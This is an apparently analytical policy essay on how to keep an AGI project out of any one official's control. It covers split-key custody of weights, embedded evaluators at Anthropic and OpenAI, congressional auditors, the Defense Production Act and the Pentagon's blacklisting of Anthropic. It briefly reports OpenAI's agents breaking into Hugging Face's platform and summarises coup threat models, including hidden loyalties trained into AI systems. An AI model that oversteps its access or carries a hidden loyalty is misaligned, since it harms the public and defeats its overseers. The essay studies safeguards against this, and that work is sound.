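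The requirement for the founders' agreement matters because the US could gain a two-thirds majority by itself. Companies could buy equity but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent, and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the American share would rise from 52 percent to about 67.5 percent. Only the founders' separate approval would then restrain the US, but the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves that approval out and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

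Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Cryptographers already know how to split a key this way.

The weights are hard to protect while the project runs the model, because the chips need them in usable form. Some hardware can keep data encrypted in memory, but researchers with physical access to the machine have broken such protections, and half of the project's machines would be in the United States. A shutdown switch might stop a takeover if the other founders used it in time, but it would not help once somebody had copied the weights.

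The allies' strongest leverage over the US may be the supply chain. The US depends on Dutch machines to make advanced chips, and on factories in Taiwan, which is not on the list of founders. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold supplies if the US went ahead alone. That threat would be much weaker once the US owned enough chips to build AGI, which might be when a President was tempted to leave.

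### The main objections

International projects can be slow, as ITER has been. Forethought argues that Intelsat took only two years to set up after Congress passed the law behind it because a small group of allies signed interim terms and left the hardest questions for later. Forethought proposes the same approach for AGI, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. But the allies at Intelsat agreed to wait because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. An American lead in AGI might grow, as Forethought acknowledges, and the US would then have less reason to accept a smaller vote.

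Adding members also increases the number of people who could leak the technology. A commenter on an online copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this could outweigh every argument for having one. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation. Forethought would limit full access to a few founders with experience of sharing secrets. That would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, since Britain was one of the closest American allies when Fuchs arrived in 1944.

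A small club of allies would leave out China, which could respond by racing to build AGI first or by stealing the weights. Forethought would encourage China to join later, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. Non-members that did not train frontier models would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade. China might not trust a promise from a project in which the US had most of the votes. MAGIC's worldwide moratorium would depend even more on Chinese cooperation.

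Critics also worry about giving one body so much power. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single country, because each member would fear the others and demand safeguards. Its plan would also forbid the project to make its AI loyal to any one country or person. Even so, concentration of power is among Forethought's main doubts about whether the plan is better than leaving development to well-regulated companies. MAGIC would concentrate power further, since it would be the world's only developer of advanced AI. If one government captured it, nobody else would have a comparable system to resist with.

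## Which parts of an AGI project could sit outside the executive?

Private companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are building the most capable AI systems in the United States. None of President Trump's main AI programmes is a government project to build AGI. The Genesis Mission applies AI to science, and the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other members include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The group will coordinate federal work on AI and report to Trump and his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next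 day that Trump had not said what powers the group would have. The group may not need new powers, because its members already hold senior posts in intelligence, defence, consumer protection and federal hiring, and Trump can dismiss any of them. A group like this would make it easier for a President to combine several agencies' powers, as Justice Gorsuch feared.

For now the government relies largely on the companies' promises. Shortly before the announcement, company executives signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

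### Should there be a single national project?

The best-known official proposal for a national project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body appointed by congressional leaders. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Companies would do much of the work under long-term contracts with the executive branch, so the President's appointees would control the money from the start.

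Supporters of a national project usually begin with security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that start-ups could not protect model weights from foreign intelligence services, and that a technology this powerful would need a government chain of command. A single project could also pool the country's chips, and its managers would not have to rush safety tests to stay ahead of an American rival.

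Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang replied in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would notice an American crash programme and might sabotage it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) objected mainly to the concentration of power, arguing that competing developers can check one another and that a single project would lose that protection. Forethought was also unsure that centralising would improve security, since one large project would be a more tempting target.

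The security argument is a better case for government help than for government ownership. Federal agencies could vet staff, guard sites and share intelligence about hackers with several companies at once. The argument about rushing is harder to answer, because competition between American companies gives them a reason to hurry. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down.

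Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained the danger of concentrated power most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their concern is that AI could replace the people whose refusal can stop a coup. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners told the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. The paper describes three ways AI could help someone seize power:

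- leaders replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to them;
- someone trains a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then rely on;
- a few people keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade or hack.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advised governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they needed one to reduce other risks, and to build in protection against coups if they went ahead.

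AI agents already do a large share of the work at Anthropic, the company that makes them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In an AGI project that worked this way, the remaining staff might not notice if a leader used the agents for an unlawful plan. But agents that write code and process contracts can't replace the soldiers and police a coup would also need, at least until machines can do that work too.

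### Sorting the project into jobs

Congress could not easily put a whole AGI project outside the executive, because the project would involve several jobs that the Constitution treats differently.

| Job | Forms that could hold it | Outside the President's control? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Contractor-operated laboratory, private corporation, trust or treaty organisation | Yes, with some legal risk | It imposes nothing on private parties |
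| Owning the computers and weights | Private corporation, trust or treaty organisation | Yes, if the holder really owns them | An owner can refuse to share its property without using public power |
| Testing and audit | Legislative-branch agency or private nonprofit | Yes, if nobody has to obey the findings | Congress may gather information through its own agents |
| Security | The owner's guards, with executive agencies for clearances and counter-espionage | Partly | The executive decides who may see state secrets |
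| Deciding who may use the system, and for what | Private owner or trust for its own system; executive agency for a government system | Depends on who owns it | Handing out a public resource under a statute is probably executive |
| Licensing or policing other developers | Executive agency, perhaps with help from a nonprofit it supervises | No | These are the powers *Slaughter* classed as executive |
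| Military use | The armed forces | No | The President is commander in chief |

The first three jobs are the easiest to separate from the executive. Research carries some legal risk because the Supreme Court, in *Bowsher*, treated interpreting a statute in order to carry it out as executive work. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the researchers a broad purpose and few instructions, as it did at the Smithsonian, and by leaving the choices to people who hold no federal office. University employees at a contractor-run laboratory already hold no federal office, although their sponsor still controls the money and the contract.

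Security is harder to separate from the executive. A laboratory can employ its own guards, and Congress already has its own force, the Capitol Police, to protect its buildings. But such guards are meant to stop thieves and trespassers, and could not hold off the Army. The executive would also keep control over security clearances under *Egan*, unless Congress wrote different rules for the project's staff.

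An independent body also could not police other developers. This limit would matter most to a project meant to be the only one in the country, because it would need an agency to stop everyone else from training powerful models. Under Judge Brown's ruling in the Amtrak case, the project could not do this itself if it competed with those developers.

The President commands the armed forces, so no outside body could direct how they used an AGI system. Congress could decide whether to pay for military uses and could prohibit some of them. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, for example, generally stops the Army from enforcing civilian law unless Congress has allowed it. An independent owner could also decline to supply the system, but would have little control over a copy the military already held.

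### Who owns the weights?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of US fissile material and custody of the country's atomic bombs. Military leaders asked for custody in 1948, and President Truman refused. But the Act did not restrict the President, because it let him order the commission to hand over weapons. By the early 1960s, the military held most of them.

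A stronger version would let the custodian refuse the President. If the government owned the weights, a law that gave someone else a veto over their use could be challenged under *Bowsher*. The custodian would have a stronger legal position if it owned them, because a company that declines to sell its product isn't carrying out any law.

A President could still try to take the weights. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. A President today might rely on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business. This power probably would not let the government demand a full copy of a model, but a court might take months to rule on that, and copying the weights could take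 hours.

Ownership also affects who may use the system. Argonne and Oak Ridge, two Energy Department laboratories run by contractors, jointly manage the INCITE programme, which awards researchers time on their supercomputers after expert review. A trust could allocate research time on an AGI system in a similar way. Requests from powerful agencies would be harder to handle, since a private owner can refuse such a customer only if it can afford the loss. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

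### Letting outsiders into an AI company

Auditors can't restrain anyone unless they can see what is happening. Outside testers used to examine a model shortly before its release, so they missed the period when the company was training it and using it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing models. Apollo Research tests AI systems for deception, and its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

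In September, after that attack, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of access vary a good deal.

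| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; pre-approved employees | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on any more |
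| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models it uses only internally |

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplies desks and equipment and says it cannot veto METR's findings. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories it may redact.

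METR's first results show how much this power matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could plausibly be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

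METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the information could help competitors move faster. That reason is believable, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason.

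METR also disagreed with its host in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that Anthropic's models from July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could judge this because it had read Anthropic's confidential risk report as well as the public one. The public report said that AI was not yet doubling the pace of research, while the confidential one called it "plausible" that the speed-up had passed a factor of two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). An evaluator who saw only finished models would have missed this difference.

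OpenAI's terms are narrower. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

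Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's own pilot as not comparable to "employee-like" access, which supports his argument as it applies to that pilot.

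One term of Transluce's agreement would suit a public auditor. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disagreements about access to that committee. So people with some authority over the company will see the evidence, even though the public won't.

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. Federal law lets them look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agencies can fine the bank or order it to change. METR has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw, an objection Gyges (2026) raised in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* before the October terms came out. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR does have an advantage in openness, since bank examiners normally keep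 their findings confidential.

### What would an auditor working for Congress need?

An auditor from GAO, or from a new agency of Congress, would need a right of entry that the project's managers could not cancel. GAO can sue for many federal agencies' records, but not for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Since the director of national intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force, a President could try to designate much of an AGI project this way. Congress would have to pass a law that expressly closes this gap.

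Even a clear right to sue might not be enough. In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force. A trial judge dismissed the case because the Comptroller General had suffered no injury that a court could remedy, and GAO did not appeal. Congress restated GAO's right to sue in a 2017 law, but a court could still dismiss a suit for the same reason. Giving auditors a permanent place inside the project, with their own accounts on its systems, would be safer because they would not have to request each document. Managers could still lock them out, but Congress would know the same day.

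GAO may inspect many government contractors' records, but it has no general right to enter a private company. Congress could make entry a condition of federal money or of access to government sites. It could also investigate companies itself, provided the inquiry helped it to legislate.

The auditors would need clearances that the executive could not withdraw without an independent review. They would also need staff who understand the technology. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said reproducing a test may require the model's weights, and that a test of the model alone can miss what the surrounding software lets it do. A GAO team might hire evaluators from a nonprofit such as METR, but METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks and covered mainly one subject. A permanent audit of a national project would need many more people.

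Funding would be another difficulty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. An evaluator that builds a business alongside the company it examines will struggle to prove its independence. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators. An auditor working for Congress would not depend on the company, but it would need Congress to commit funding several years ahead.

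The auditors would have to examine people as well as models. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate on how capable the systems are, whether they behave as their developers intend, and whether monitors would notice if they did not. But an official planning a coup might have a perfectly obedient system. To find that official, auditors would need tamper-proof records of who gave the system which instructions, who changed its training, and who copied the weights. They would also need to test the model for hidden loyalties, which is still hard to do reliably.

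Whoever ran the project should not decide what Congress could read. Auditors could publish their report without technical secrets and give the full text to leaders of both parties on the relevant committees, much as Transluce will give its full findings to OpenAI's board committee. The leaders would all need to receive it at the same time, or a President's allies in the majority could withhold it from the minority.

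Under *Buckley*, auditors appointed by Congress could not sue to halt the project, and a law letting them order a halt would probably be unconstitutional under *Bowsher*. A private owner could instead promise in its charter to stop training if an auditor found a serious breach. But if Congress required that promise in return for funding and had its own auditor judge whether a breach had occurred, the arrangement would resemble the airport review board that the Supreme Court struck down in 1991. It would be legally safer to give that role to a private evaluator that the owner chose and Congress could not dismiss.

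## Could a combination of forms keep one official from taking control?

An auditor can only report, a laboratory usually depends on one sponsor, and a treaty partner could seize whatever is in its territory. Combining these forms might protect an AGI project better than any one of them, if an official who took control of one body would still need the others.

In a hypothetical arrangement, Congress pays for an AGI laboratory through a cooperative agreement with a nonprofit consortium of universities. The consortium owns the building, the computers and the model weights, whereas contractors at Energy Department laboratories generally do not own such assets. An auditor who answers to Congress has an office at the laboratory and can read the records of who copied the weights, changed the training or gave the system instructions. A treaty partner runs a second site, which stores an encrypted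 copy of the weights. The executive still runs military operations and licenses other developers.

The consortium, a private trust, the government department that pays for the work, the treaty partner and a second allied government each hold one part of the key to the model's weights. Any four of them can unlock the weights to start or copy the model. The auditor has no part, because a veto for an agent of Congress would probably be unconstitutional under *Bowsher* and the 1991 airports ruling. Only three of the holders are in the United States, so a President who directed the department and forced both private bodies to cooperate would still need a fourth part.

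### Five moves against the project

Suppose a President wants command of the project and has loyal people at the top of every department. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Move | Who has to cooperate | Likely delay | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the leaders | The consortium's board, to replace the laboratory's director | Weeks or months | Very little for a federal official; fair procedure for a director who loses a clearance |
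| Stop the money | The White House budget office and the sponsoring department | Until the consortium's reserves run out | Release of the money, if anyone has the right to sue |
| End the agreement | The sponsoring department | Months | A pause until the department justifies itself, or only compensation |
| Invoke emergency or procurement law | Officials who sign the orders, and companies that obey them | Days or weeks | Suspension of the order, though judges often defer on national security |
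| Seize the machines | Armed agents and skilled technicians | Hours | Return of the machines, but no sure way to recover copies |

The President could replace the head of the department in a day and gain the government's part of the key. The laboratory's director works for the consortium, so the President would have to pressure the consortium's board or suspend the director's security clearance, a decision courts hardly review. The consortium could reduce this risk by entrusting its part of the key to the whole board, so that a new director would have no power to copy the weights.

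Funding is a greater weakness. A year's reserve for a laboratory of this kind could cost billions of dollars, and Congress would have to provide it at the start. Without a reserve, the scientists might leave before a court ruled, as some did at the atmospheric research centre in Colorado.

If Congress forbade the kind of clause that let the government order a transfer in Colorado, the consortium would keep its property when the agreement ended, so ending it would do less harm than usual. A judge blocked the Colorado transfer eleven weeks after the lawsuit began. The consortium might not get a similar order, because in 2025 the Supreme Court indicated that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in a specialist court that mainly awards money.

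A President could make all five moves in the same week, so these delays would run at the same time, and the project is only as safe as its defence against the quickest move.

### What emergency law allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the President direct private industry for national defence. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I, the part that compels companies. Under the first, the government can put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, which agencies do routinely, and can make a company accept a contract. Under the second, it can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the President thinks necessary. Administrations have rarely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so courts have said little about its limits.

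Much depends on whether the government can demand something a company does not already sell. Some agencies think it can, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, replied that Congress would have clearly said so if it had meant to allow this. The regulations generally let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply. Rozenshtein found good arguments for and against the Pentagon's power to demand Anthropic's model, Claude, without the company's restrictions on use. A demand to retrain the model seemed harder to defend because it looked more like an order for a new product.

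On this reasoning, the consortium should never sell anyone a copy of its weights. If it sold only the use of a model running on its own computers, it could respond to an order for a copy by arguing that it did not supply that product. It would still have little defence against an order to serve the Pentagon first. A President might therefore make heavy use of the system without holding the weights. The auditor's access to the records would matter most in that case.

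Refusing a valid order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expected a company to comply under protest and ask a court to block the order temporarily. The court might do so within days, but that would be too late to keep the weights from being copied. In the example, the consortium could not hand over a usable copy, and an American order would not bind the two allied governments.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration was still relying on the Act for fuel production in October. A House committee had voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would restrict the Title I powers to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The restraint would be modest, since the President declares national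 emergencies.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the law behind the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court. Under it, a President who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. That could stop the consortium from sending chips, money or software to the second site. A President might also argue that the allies' parts of the key gave them an interest in the American copy, and freeze that too. Freezing property does not make the government its owner, and the Act allows confiscation only of certain foreign property, when the United States is fighting or has been attacked. The Supreme Court has also refused to read vast powers into the Act, striking down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

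A President could also gain control more subtly, through classification. Presidents set most of the rules for state secrets by executive order. Under the 2009 order, officials can classify information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Information from a federally funded laboratory might qualify. If the weights were classified, the consortium would still own them, but the executive would decide which scientists, trustees, auditors and allies could see them. Congress could declare by law that the consortium does not produce the weights for the government, but a President would probably reply that the Constitution itself gives the President control over national security secrets, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Egan*.

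### How the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

The administration used procurement law against Anthropic in their dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon.

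Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, with opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), blocked the measures within a month and ruled against the government in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, given the company no chance to respond, and exceeded the law on supply-chain risks. The day after the Pentagon completed the designation, one of its senior officials wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

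The D.C. Circuit heard a challenge to the Pentagon's use of a second procurement law to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the Pentagon's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

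On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

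Lin gave the stronger answer to the fear of deliberate sabotage. She found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any similar model. Katsas's concern is harder to dismiss if it is about a model stopping because of its training, but it would then apply to every supplier that trains a model to refuse some requests.

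In the dispute, Anthropic's restrictions on military use existed only in its contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude or enforce the restrictions by technical means. The consortium would face the same problem if a custodian gave away a copy, because the custodian could rely only on the recipient's promise to respect any limits on its use.

The other danger is that the consortium could lose its suppliers. A chipmaker or builder with large military contracts would have dropped Anthropic rather than lose those contracts. Lin held that no law allowed Hegseth to impose that ban, but similar pressure on the consortium's suppliers could halt the laboratory before a judge intervened. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures returned. A consortium with one main sponsor would be far less able to absorb such a loss.

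Lin's ruling also left the government free to end its contracts lawfully. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no constitutional or statutory power to give his order. Even a complete victory in court would therefore not require a President to keep funding the consortium.

### Seizing the machines

In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman less than eight weeks after he took over the steel mills on 8 April 1952. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a President's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution. Truman's role as commander in chief did not allow him to take private property at home to keep factories working, even with American troops fighting in Korea.

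Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later cases. He thought a President's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when the President acted against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered giving Presidents a general power to seize plants during strikes and had decided against it. A law that forbade the executive to take the consortium's computers or weights would put a future President in the same position.

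The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Truman had not followed its procedure. That part of the Act lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A 1948 law still lets a President take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but the government must pay fairly for it. The law covers "articles or materials", and a court would have to decide whether model weights count as either. Congress could settle the question by exempting the project from the law.

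Truman's seizure of the steel mills was easy to reverse because the companies' own managers had kept running them. With an AGI system, the government could keep a copy even after a court ordered it to return everything. Courts may also act slowly. In 2025, a judge voided the administration's takeover of the US Institute of Peace two months after it happened, and an appeals court suspended her ruling the next month.

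The split key would help if the agents found the computers switched off, because they would have only an encrypted file and at most three parts of the key. If they arrived while the model was running, skilled technicians might be able to extract the weights from the chips' memory. The laboratory could program the machines to erase everything if someone tampered with them, but no such protection is certain to work. The copy at the second site would let the project continue elsewhere but would not undo the theft.

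But a President could not do this quietly, because armed agents would have to enter private property without clear legal authority, and technicians would have to help them. Some agents or technicians might refuse. If they all obeyed, the legal arrangements would have failed, and the outcome would depend on whether the machines erased the weights in time.

### Rules that work inside the executive

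The government's part of the key would be the easiest for a President to obtain, but Congress could make that harder without protecting anyone from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must carry out their work, and that the National Transportation Safety Board already needs a minimum number of members to act.

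In the example, Congress could give the department's part of the key to a commission of five people confirmed by the Senate, and require four votes to use it. If a President dismissed two members, the commission could not act until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement. But it also could not approve payments in the meantime, and a President might use this to cut off the project's funding. The law should therefore require payments to continue unless the commission votes to stop them.

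Congress can also make dismissals costly. Nielson and Walker (2023), in *Congress’s Anti-Removal Power*, argue that a President will hesitate to fire a capable official if the Senate might reject the successor. They suggest three ways to strengthen this effect:

- require the President to give reasons for a dismissal;
- raise the number of votes the Senate needs to end debate on a nominee;
- stop Presidents from avoiding the Senate by using temporary appointees.

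Their best example is the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks. To dismiss a Comptroller, the President only has to give the Senate reasons, yet apparently no President has dismissed one in more than 150 years. Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside departments, had a similar record. When Ronald Reagan dismissed all of them on taking office in 1981, the Senate refused to confirm replacements until he had renominated five. Over the next forty years, Presidents removed only three Senate-confirmed inspectors general.

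That record ended in January 2025, when Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once without the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. A duty to give reasons does little to restrain a President who is willing to be criticized for a dismissal.

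The Senate's power to refuse confirmation is a stronger tool, as the stalled nomination at GAO shows, but it depends on who controls the Senate. A higher voting threshold would protect the project only as long as a majority of senators respected it. Senate majorities lowered the threshold for most nominees in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominees in 2017.

The rule on temporary appointees may be the most useful of the three. If the law named a career official to serve during a vacancy, a President would gain less by creating the vacancy. The protection would be incomplete, because the President might be able to dismiss the career official too.

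### Would this only change who captures the project?

Voters cannot dismiss a university trustee or an allied prime minister. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that when a single President is in charge, people who see power used badly know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in the Anthropic case, applies the same principle to AI. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold an important technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

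A serious objection to any plan that hands an AGI project to an independent board is that taking the project away from the President could give it to whoever was best at influencing the people involved in it. A laboratory director with sole control of the weights could misuse them as easily as a President, and voters could not remove that director. Large donors might influence the universities, AI companies might offer the scientists better jobs, and members of Congress might demand favours in return for funding.

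A combination of forms could keep one official from taking control if it gives no holder command. In the example, the consortium runs the laboratory but needs the agreement of three other holders before it can start the model on new machines or copy the weights. The trust and the allies can refuse, but they cannot direct the research or use the system themselves. Roberts's rule covers officers who use executive power, and a private owner does not use executive power by keeping its own property.

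Elected politicians could still overrule the consortium if they acted together. Congress could pass a law, with the President's signature or over a veto, requiring the consortium to sell the weights to the government. Truman lacked such authorization from Congress when he seized the steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown*. Voters would know whom to blame for such a law. The holders could also publish their votes by name, so that voters could judge whether a refusal was reasonable and press Congress to overrule it.

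Roberts's remedy also works only after the event. Voters can punish a President for a bad interest-rate policy or a foolish lawsuit at the next election. But an official who had taken control of AGI might interfere with that election or ignore the result, so the case for requiring several people to agree beforehand is stronger for AGI than it was for the FTC.

However, five holders provide little protection if the same few universities choose both the consortium's board and the trustees, or if one company pays for both. The board and the trustees would need different appointing bodies and separate funding. The two allied governments could together block a release, and they might demand trade concessions for their consent.

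Collecting four consents could also take too long in an emergency, such as a cyberattack on the power grid. The holders could approve some defensive uses in advance and let the laboratory's staff decide when to start them. A President who wanted more control would then try to widen the list of approved uses or describe an ordinary political problem as an emergency. The auditor would have to check each use against the list and immediately tell both parties in Congress about any that did not fit.
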